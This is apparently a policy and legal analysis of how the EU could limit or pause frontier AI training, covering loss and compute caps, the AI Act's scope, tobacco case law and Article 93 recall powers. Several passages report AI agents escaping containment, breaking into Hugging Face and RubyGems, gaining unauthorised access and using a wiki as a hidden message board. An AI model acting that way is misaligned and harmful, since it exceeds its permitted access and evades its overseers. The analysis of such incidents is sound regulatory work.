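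For a drafter, a limit on loss has some of the advantages of limits on both compute and capability. A company can monitor loss during training and stop when it reaches the limit. A more efficient algorithm doesn't help the company evade the limit, because loss measures how well the model predicts, regardless of how much compute the training used.

But loss doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Much recent progress has come from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 compared with 0.902, but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure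 of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. If the law had frozen loss slightly below GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

A limit on pretraining loss may now be reached much sooner than before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss would have lasted more than two years at the old rate, but would last less than four months at the new one.

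Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict (Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A shared test set and a common unit of text would help. Deliberate cheating is a bigger problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, its perplexity would be infinite, and it would comply with any limit on how low perplexity may go. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

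Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a loss limit as part of a wider set of rules. They worry most that companies would keep inventing better algorithms without using them. If the limit were lifted, a company broke it, or somebody stole the algorithms, progress could catch up very quickly. A pause on large training runs has the same weakness, which is a reason to consider restricting research on algorithms as well.

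### A line of research

Banning a line of research would be censorship if it stopped people from publishing or discussing ideas about AI. The recent proposals are narrower. They limit how much computing power companies may use to make AI more capable, so they would not restrict theoretical work done without computers.

The difficulty in forbidding a line of research is defining it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that slows progress if companies do less of the work, that holds up when companies relabel their projects, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three conditions, but it would restrict safety research. They therefore allow exceptions. They accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and would rather restrict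 some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also disregard activities that need little computing power.

A team that trains a model to admit when it doesn't know something might call this safety research, because honest models are easier to oversee. But the same training makes the product more useful and might improve the model's reasoning in general. Under Westover and Sheffield's philosophy, an auditor in doubt should count the work as capability research, but a court would probably want a clearer rule before letting a regulator fine anyone.

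In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it spends on capability research from 64% to 19% and uses most of the rest to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping the capability research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" of rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

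To make the disclosures possible, a company would log every job on its chips, including details such as the type of work and how long it took. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough against companies determined to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures, but no regulator has tried the system on an unwilling company.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. In this model, if a cap cut a company's research compute from 64% to 19% of a fixed total and nothing else changed, progress would slow to about 58% of its previous speed. If AI tools then made its research labour 2.7 times as productive, progress would return to its previous speed. A cap on the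 share would also weaken as the company bought more chips, because 19% of a much larger total could exceed the old 64%.

The equation is only one way of describing research. Tadepalli and METR disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. METR attributed 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company also expanded its research compute in response, which brings AI's share below half and makes restrictions on research compute more attractive. If METR is closer to right, a drafter might prefer to restrict how much AI research AI may do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to measure how much AI research AI does, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

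### Using one object to decide when another applies

A law could combine compute and capability. Compute is known earliest, so it could determine which training runs need permission. The threshold could be low, because exceeding it would not by itself be an offence. Whether a particular run may continue could then depend on capability tests of interim versions. The developer of a large weather model would have to complete some paperwork and testing, but could finish its work. This is close to the conditional licensing that Kaminski thinks lawmakers overlook.

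Such a law would still miss a dangerous model trained below the compute limit, and the limit would need lowering as algorithms improved. A cap on research compute would slow that improvement, but it would be the most intrusive part of the law because auditors would need continuous access to records that companies consider among their most valuable secrets. A drafter could reasonably leave the cap out of a short pause and accept some algorithmic progress, but leaving it out of a pause meant to last several years would let companies resume with much better algorithms.

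## Establishing whether EU law allows a ban on training and research

A law that selected training runs by compute and used capability tests to decide whether they could continue would regulate a company long before it had a product. Whether the EU could pass such a law depends partly on the AI Act's current scope, which legislators can amend, and partly on the EU's treaties, which change only if every member state agrees.

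### What the Act leaves out

Article 2 sets the scope of the whole Act, so it also limits what a new point in Article 5 could cover. *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the text as it stands after the Digital Omnibus. Three of its exclusions matter for a frontier limit:

- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before somebody places it on the market or puts it into service.
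- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models, and their output, if somebody developed them and put them into service solely for scientific research and development.
- Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

A company developing a chatbot is exempt under Article 2(8) until it starts supplying or using the chatbot. A university that builds a model only to study how neural networks store facts is exempt under Article 2(6), even if it uses the model for years.

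According to Recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the research exclusions exist to respect freedom of science. The recital also exempts "product-oriented" research until the product is on the market or in service, so a commercial laboratory preparing its next model benefits as much as a university.

Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI could argue that this limit does not apply to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because their escape was an accident and not a trial of that kind.

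### One model from training to release

Suppose Locksmith's maker is based in Lyon and plans a successor that will take 3 × 10^25 operations to train. That is above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

| Stage | What the company does | Does the Act apply? | Do the Article 5 bans apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reserves chips for the training run | The European Commission expects a notification if the company means to supply the model in the EU | No |
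| Training | Trains the model and refines it | Article 2(8) excludes the work, though the Commission counts it as part of the model's life | No |
| Laboratory tests | Tries out hacking skills on a simulated network | No, for the same reason | No |
| Internal use | Adds an interface and lets its engineers use the system to write code for the next model | Probably, but lawyers disagree | Probably, if the system does something on the list |
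| Release | Sells access to banks | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Companies should estimate the compute before that run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. They should then assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, which on this reading includes training.

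However, these duties apply to providers, and a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only by placing it on the market. The Lyon company intends to sell its model, so it would be wise to notify the Commission and keep records from the start. A company that never meant to release its model could argue that the duties didn't apply to it. In either case, notifying the Commission of the run would not make the run illegal.

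Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in frontier models, considers planning, pre-training and post-training all to be outside the Act's scope. But Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, thinks Article 2(8) might exempt only some of these activities.

### Models that stay inside the company

The disputed row in the table could be the most important one, because a rule that applies only from release would come too late if the danger lies in how companies use models internally before then. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and METR reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. Companies use such models to help build their successors.

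In an analysis revised in May 2026, Pistillo regards the Act's application to internal use as an open question, but finds more arguments for it than against. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use and doesn't require an outside customer. A company whose employees work with the system in the EU would also be a deployer.

General-purpose models are more difficult, because Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market and not putting them into service. Recital 97 partly closes the gap. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* reproduces the relevant sentences, which amount to four rules:

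- If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties for models do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before it places them on the market.

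The Lyon engineers' coding assistant seems to satisfy the first rule, and the third appears to override the exemption for internal processes. The company's best defence is the fourth rule, since its engineers use the model only for development. But one can read that rule as covering only research on the model itself, not work the model does on something else. A recital alone cannot settle the question.

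The company might also claim that its assistant exists solely for scientific research under Article 2(6). The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which uses scale and purpose to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. On that approach, training a model to deceive in order to study deception in a controlled setting would be scientific, while using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently or to write code for its next commercial model would be product-oriented. Pistillo concedes that scale is an unreliable guide, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still purely scientific. Purpose can also be unclear, since a discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product.

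The European Commission takes an intermediate position, counting a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. That probably covers an assistant that the Lyon company's whole product depends on, but a company could dispute what counts as "essential".

Reading "putting into service" to include internal use seems the better interpretation for frontier models, though it is far from certain. If that reading is correct, a new point in Article 5 that banned putting a system with certain capabilities into service would already stop a company from using that system to build the next one. Legislators would need to amend Article 2 only if they also wanted to stop the training.

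### Training outside the EU

The Act applies to foreign companies that place a model on the EU market, but it does not regulate how they train models they keep off that market. A Californian developer can avoid the Act's duties for models by keeping its model off the EU market. If a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the European Commission's guidelines normally treat the Californian developer as the model's provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, the European firm becomes the provider.

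The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems when the output is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an AI research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff, who use them. The Act might then cover the research system, but the company could avoid this by keeping the results outside the EU.

A drafter could instead make access to the European market depend on how a company trained its model. The EU's 2024 regulation on forced labour is a precedent, as it will keep products made with forced labour off the EU market wherever the work took place. An AI version might forbid anyone to supply a model in the EU if its training exceeded a limit without a permit. European inspectors would need records from foreign developers to enforce it. A developer that could earn more from using its model privately than from selling it in Europe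 would have little reason to comply.

### The power to regulate the internal market

Even if legislators deleted Article 2(8), they would still lack the authority to ban training, because the EU may act only where its treaties give it a power. The original Act cites two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* shows. Article 16 concerns data protection, so it offers little support for a training ban. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws to establish the internal market and keep it working. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, rests on Article 114 alone, so that article is also the legal basis for the new bans on deepfakes and child sexual abuse material.

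The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* justifies using this power by arguing that national authorities might respond to AI in different ways and so fragment the market. The Act's first recital mentions a uniform framework for the "development" of AI, as well as for its sale and use. Supporters of a training ban could cite it, but a recital cannot create a power that the treaty does not grant.

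The leading case on the limits of Article 114 concerns cigarettes. In 1998 the EU banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and Germany challenged the directive. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), the judges annulled all of it. Article 114, which then had a different number, did not give the EU "a general power to regulate the internal market". The Court set several conditions:

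- A measure must genuinely aim to improve how the internal market works. Differences between national laws and an abstract risk of obstacles to trade are not enough.
- It may prevent future obstacles, but those obstacles must be likely.
- It may remove distortions of competition, but only appreciable ones.
- It may include rules that do nothing for trade themselves, if they are necessary to stop people from circumventing rules that do.

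The judges applied these conditions to each kind of advertising. Magazines cross borders, and member states were increasingly restricting tobacco advertisements, so magazines would probably have become harder to sell abroad. The EU could therefore have banned tobacco advertisements in magazines. But it could not ban them on posters, parasols and ashtrays, because a ban would not make those products easier to trade. The EU later passed a narrower ban, which the Court upheld in 2006.

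A chatbot sold in 27 countries resembles the magazines in the Court of Justice's first tobacco advertising case (C-376/98), where the Court accepted that an EU advertising ban could in principle protect trade between member states. A training run whose result never leaves a building in Lyon is closer to the café ashtrays in the same case, for which the Court rejected that justification. An EU ban could also be defended as preventing conflicts between national rules, but no member state is publicly known to have banned frontier training, so it would be difficult to show that such conflicts are likely. The argument would be stronger if two member states passed different compute limits, so people who want an EU ban might do well to seek national ones first.

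The advertising directive also failed because it let member states impose stricter rules and did not guarantee that compliant products could circulate freely. A frontier limit should include such a guarantee, but member states might then not be allowed to set a lower limit than the EU's.

The Court's remarks on competition give more support to a ban on training. Some countries allowed tobacco sponsorship and others did not, so organisers moved sports events across borders, with considerable effects on the businesses involved. The Court thought this could justify banning certain kinds of sponsorship. Similarly, a company facing a limit on training runs in one member state could rent a data centre in another. The Court also accepted that differences in production costs can distort competition, and pointed to EU rules on waste from titanium dioxide factories, which regulated how companies made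 a product, not just what they sold.

### What the tobacco bans allow

Snus is moist tobacco that users put under the lip. The EU bans its sale in every member state except Sweden, which is exempt because snus use is traditional there (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-151/17*, 2018). The manufacturer Swedish Match challenged the ban twice and lost both times, first in the same court's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 14 December 2004* and again in 2018.

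A total ban on a product can count as a measure that improves the market. In 2004 the Court held that because national rules on snus differed, the EU could harmonise them at whatever level of protection it chose. Depending on the circumstances, the judges held, this can mean prohibiting a product definitively or provisionally, and the provisional option is useful to anyone drafting a pause.

The second challenge relied more on general principles. The Court found that the ban did not breach the principles of non-discrimination, proportionality or subsidiarity, or the fundamental rights that Swedish Match had invoked (Delhomme, *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court*). Subsidiarity means that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough by themselves. It would be easy to argue that member states cannot limit frontier models well enough by themselves,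 because companies can copy the models across a border in minutes.

The snus cases are good authority for a ban on releasing frontier models, but they concern sales. The 2002 judgment that Slater discusses in *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited* is a better precedent for a ban on making something. The directive in that case capped the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarettes, including those made in the EU only for export. The manufacturers objected that exports had nothing to do with the internal market. The Court upheld the cap because exported cigarettes might be brought back illegally and undermine the limits within the EU. Slater notes that critics have often accused the EU's legislators and judges of treating the power to harmonise laws as unlimited.

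EU rules can apply to a laboratory that makes nothing for sale. The consent rules for genetically modified micro-organisms are an example, but they rest on the EU's power to protect the environment, not on Article 114. That power also covers human health, so a drafter might try to use it for models that could help create pathogens. It would be much less suitable for a model whose main danger was hacking.

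### Research, business and proportionality

Even where the EU has the power to legislate, it must respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 13 provides that scientific research shall be free of constraint, and Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights if it leaves their essence intact and is proportionate to an aim of general interest.

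The Digital Omnibus's defence of the deepfake ban would be of limited help in justifying a ban on training. Recital 14 deals with freedom of expression and freedom to conduct a business but does not mention freedom of research, presumably because the ban does not cover development. Legislators who banned training would have to write their own justification for limiting freedom of research.

The Court judges proportionality by asking whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. It usually defers to the legislators on complex technical and political choices unless a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

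A training ban would have difficulty meeting the suitability requirement. Companies do most frontier training outside the EU, and the Lyon company could move its training run to Texas. The risk to Europeans might then be unchanged, with fewer European regulators able to monitor it. Supporters could reply that the EU has to start somewhere if it wants other countries to follow. Judges might well leave that political argument to politicians.

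The measure must also pursue its aim in a "consistent and systematic manner", a requirement of the 2018 judgment quoted by the Consumer Choice Center, a campaign group that criticises the snus ban. Swedish Match had complained that other tobacco products stayed on sale, but it lost the case. So the Court tolerates some inconsistency, but a law that stopped new training while leaving equally capable models on the market would be open to the same complaint.

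The form of the ban would probably depend on whether milder measures could achieve the same aim. Opponents would propose better security at laboratories, limits on internal use, or a permit for each large training run. A ban that ended when a company demonstrated safe containment would be easier to defend than a permanent one, because it would be close to a permit. Exempting small runs and safety research would also make the ban easier to defend. A university group training a model with 10^21 operations has a strong claim to freedom of research and poses little of the danger.

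The precautionary principle helps supporters of a training ban justify it when the evidence of risk is uncertain. The treaties mention the principle for environmental policy, and the Court has extended it to health. In its 1998 judgments on British beef during the "mad cow" crisis, the Court accepted that the EU's institutions could act before the seriousness of a risk was fully known. They still need some scientific basis. In 2002 a lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed but stressed that precaution cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk. Test results and documented incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in would therefore support a training ban better than forecasts about models that nobody has built. The principle only helps to justify using the EU's existing powers and does not give it new ones.

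### National security

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. An EU ban therefore could not stop a defence ministry from training its own frontier model, even if the ban were written into Article 5 of the AI Act. This gap is considerable because governments are among the most likely customers for a model that can break into networks.

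The gap is narrower for private companies. In 2020, in cases about telephone and internet data, the Court held that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security, and that EU rules could still govern what the telecoms companies did. By analogy, the EU might be able to restrict a commercial developer even if an army was one of its customers. The Act's own exclusion depends on the word "exclusively", so a model that the Lyon company sold to both banks and the army would not qualify. The EU would find it much harder to restrict a developer that worked only for the army.

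### The case for and against a lawful training ban

Supporters would do best to begin with a ban on release, which the snus judgments support, and present the training ban as a way to protect it. If someone steals or leaks a trained model's files, no authority can take them off the market, and the ban on release has failed. The Court upheld the cap on exported cigarettes by similar reasoning, and files are much easier to smuggle than cigarettes. Supporters could add that different national limits would drive training from one member state to another, as different sponsorship rules drove sports events. They could also be open about safety being a central aim, because the Court held in the advertising case that public health may be a decisive factor once the market conditions are met.

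Opponents would answer that the market conditions are not met. Judges must check whether a law really pursues its stated aim, and the obvious aim of a training ban is to prevent certain models from existing. It would not make any product easier to sell across a border. The cigarette cap applied to an industry that was already producing billions of the same item for sale, while a research model might never become a product. If the worry is theft, the EU could require laboratories to protect their files better. Opponents could also point out that if the EU may ban research whenever the result might leak onto the market, it could ban almost any research. The Court of Justice rejected that kind of unlimited power in its judgment of 2000.

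A general ban on AI research would probably be unlawful under Article 114, as opponents argue. Their argument is weaker against a temporary ban on very large training runs by companies that sell AI, especially if several member states had already begun to pass their own limits. The Court could reasonably decide such a case either way. A ban on releasing or putting into service models with specified dangerous capabilities is the most likely to be upheld, because it is close to what the Court has already allowed.

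### Which obstacles an amendment could remove

| Obstacle | Where it comes from | What an ordinary amendment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 covers only supply and use | The Act | Add training to the forbidden acts |
| Article 2(8) excludes development | The Act | Make an exception for the new ban |
| Article 2(6) excludes scientific research | The Act, reflecting a Charter right | Narrow the exclusion, but the right remains |
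| No definition of a training run | The Act | Add one |
| Doubt about internal use | The Act's wording | State that internal use counts |
| Military and national security exclusion | The Act and the treaties | Narrow the wording for private companies, but leave states' own security work alone |
| A genuine link to the internal market | The treaties | Nothing, though good evidence and a free-movement clause would help |
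| Proportionality and fundamental rights | The treaties and the Charter | Nothing, though a time limit and exemptions would help |

If Article 114 proved too weak, the EU could turn to Article 352 of the same treaty, which allows it to pursue the treaties' objectives when the treaties give it no specific power to do so. But Article 352 requires the consent of the European Parliament and a unanimous vote in the Council, so a single government that hoped to attract AI companies could block the law. Every member state would have to ratify a treaty amendment that created a new power.

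In the tobacco advertising case, the Court accepted that the EU could lawfully have banned some advertising, but the directive's ban was so general that separating the lawful part would have meant rewriting it. The Court therefore annulled the whole directive. A drafter who wants to ban both training and release should put them in separate points that each make sense alone, so that a court could annul the training ban without annulling the release ban.

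## Finding other powers that can stop a frontier model

The EU may not need a new ban to get a particular model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under Article 93 of the AI Act to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power is separate from the bans in Article 5. A risk-based law can therefore stop a frontier model that is already on sale without using its prohibited-practice tier, but stopping one in training is harder.

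### Which models carry the extra duties

Article 51 of the Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act relies on the 10^25 presumption, which covers the Lyon company's successor to Locksmith. Under Article 52 the company may argue that its model is an exception, but the burden is on the company, and the Commission can reject its argument.

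The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the size of its training data and its number of users. An alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt this. The panel has 60 independent experts who advise the Commission, and a simple majority of them must support an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission could therefore designate a dangerous model trained with so little compute that a fixed limit would miss it, but somebody outside the company would first have to notice the danger.

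Articles 53 and 54 apply to ordinary general-purpose models too. They require paperwork, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, and a representative in the EU for foreign providers. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
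- protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering

Article 55 does not set a level of risk at which a provider must abandon the model. A provider that has done its best to reduce a risk may release the model even if a large risk remains, unless the Commission intervenes.

### Article 93, step by step

Suppose the Lyon company releases its model after hurried testing, and security researchers show that it will break into hospital networks for almost anyone who asks. The Commission could proceed as follows:

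1. It requests documents and information under Article 91, such as the company's test results.
2. If these are not enough, or the Scientific Panel has raised an alert, it evaluates the model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and every level of access that employees have. It can even require the company to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the testers.
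3. It may open a "structured dialogue". If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.
4. It requests measures under Article 93. These can be compliance with Articles 53 and 54, steps to reduce the risk, or restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
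5. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. It first sends preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to answer them. The company can then take the fine to the EU's Court of Justice.

Refusing a measure the Commission requests under Article 93 is itself an offence, with the same maximum fine as other breaches of the model rules, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The fine may not deter a company that expects to earn more by keeping its model on sale, and Article 93 does not let the Commission switch the model off itself.

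Article 93 is worded most loosely on withdrawal and recall, its strictest measure. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets the Commission require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU, but lets it require a withdrawal or recall where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue that it need not evaluate a model before recalling it. The company would reply that a harsher measure can hardly require less evidence, and a court would probably have some sympathy with that.

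A recall is also less effective for some models than for others. The Lyon company runs its model on its own computers, so it can cut off European customers in an afternoon. If it had published the weights for anyone to download, it could remove the link, but copies already downloaded would remain.

### The emergency order

The five steps could take months, but the Commission can order interim measures before it opens any proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August, provides for these measures, which include preventing a model "from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

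This power is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency stop for a frontier model, and it seems to allow an order before the model goes on sale. It requires an infringement, but that is not much of an obstacle. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, and a model attacking hospitals would be evidence that its provider had not done so.

The emergency order's legal basis is less secure, because the Commission adopted the regulation itself under two articles of the Act that let it lay down procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that a power to write procedures does not include a power to keep products off the market. The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only lets it act sooner. No court has considered the question. The order would be safer to rely on if Parliament and the Council wrote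 it into the Act.

### A promise to stop

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes closest of any EU document to stopping development, but it is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It sets out how providers can meet their duties. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is the best-known company that refused to sign.

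The Code's safety chapter concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and decides which levels it would accept, with a margin for error. It then tests the model against these levels and may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and where necessary keep it off the market or withdraw it.

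As written, this is a pause on development as well as release that starts when a model reaches a certain capability and ends when safeguards improve. But each company sets its own levels and decides whether its model has reached them. A company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous result in its own favor. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code, and a signatory can leave the Code. Christoph expects companies outside the Code to receive more information requests, a fairly mild penalty for a company that would otherwise have to stop training.

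### Approval before sale

A high-risk AI system may not go on sale until it has passed a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. But a model stays on sale under Article 93 until the Commission acts.

For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the check itself. Outside bodies mainly check certain biometric systems, along with products such as medical devices that already needed an outside check.

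The high-risk rules do not cover frontier models as such, because they apply to systems with particular uses. A drafter could borrow their structure and forbid anyone to supply a model above a compute threshold until an independent assessor had cleared it, much as new medicines need approval before sale. The assessor would need a standard for deciding which models pass. Technical standards for high-risk AI are already late, and one for containing a model that can break into networks would be harder to write than one for software that sorts CVs.

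### What the Commission has done since August

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In late August it sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers, according to the timeline in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Researchers had just reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May.

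Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes the investigation that Euronews reported in October into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act, which has a research exclusion, covers testing at all.

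It is unclear whether OpenAI reported another incident on time. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks, while Article 55 requires a report without undue delay. Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

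As of early December 2026, no restriction, withdrawal, recall or emergency order is publicly known. That is not surprising after four months of enforcement. When the Commission began enforcing its law on online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months, but Christoph points out that none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The struggle over Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models for hacking and defending computers, suggests that regulators may find it as hard to get access to a model as to decide what to do about it. Devdiscourse's *European Commission Engages with AI Leaders OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI was willing to give the Commission access to its new model, while talks with Anthropic continued without any detail on access. By then or soon afterwards, Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Agence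 Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, pointed out that access would become mandatory where necessary from August.

ENISA got access to the newer Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). An American order barred foreigners from the model for more than two weeks of that time, so Anthropic was not responsible for the whole delay. But a regulator that first sees a model three months after its release can't prevent what happens in those months.

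The EU also has few people to do the testing. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Von der Leyen's call to "pace the frontier"

On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The phrase came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Four days earlier he had urged rival labs to improve their models more slowly, host outside evaluators, and seek an exemption from American antitrust law so that they could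 coordinate. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued the opposite.

Von der Leyen justified the call by saying that the companies' own chief executives thought it was time to slow down on self-improving models. This is useful to a drafter because the head of the institution that proposes EU laws has accepted that the pace of development is a public concern. But she offered to help companies do something they had said they wanted, and did not propose to require it.

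The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the official list of initiatives from the speech, announces a legislative proposal for the next day that would set age limits on children's use of social media. For frontier AI, it instead announces the meeting with the labs and continued work with partner countries on evaluation, verification and early warning. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and had no answer for what it would do if nobody could show that a system was under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute objected that the speech copied Amodei's language almost wholesale.

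Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. As of early December, it is not publicly known to have taken place. The Scientific Panel did hold a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The 27 national leaders held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November, with briefings from the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the head of the French developer Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the agenda put competitiveness first. The Commission is not publicly known to have proposed a new ban, a stronger Article 93 or any other change to the Act to carry out the call.

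### California and New York

American states have come closer to banning the release of a dangerous model, but none of the bans lasted long enough to take effect.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut everything down, including the training run. It could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued to enforce these rules.

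Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That objection has held up fairly well, since developers can now do much more with the same compute. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, which is the same argument that supports use bans.

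Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. It does not prohibit any model, but a large developer must follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic's framework rules out releasing a model above some level of risk and the company releases one anyway, it breaks California law. The company can change the framework if it publishes its reasons, but the state can enforce it until then, which gives the framework more force than the EU's Code has.

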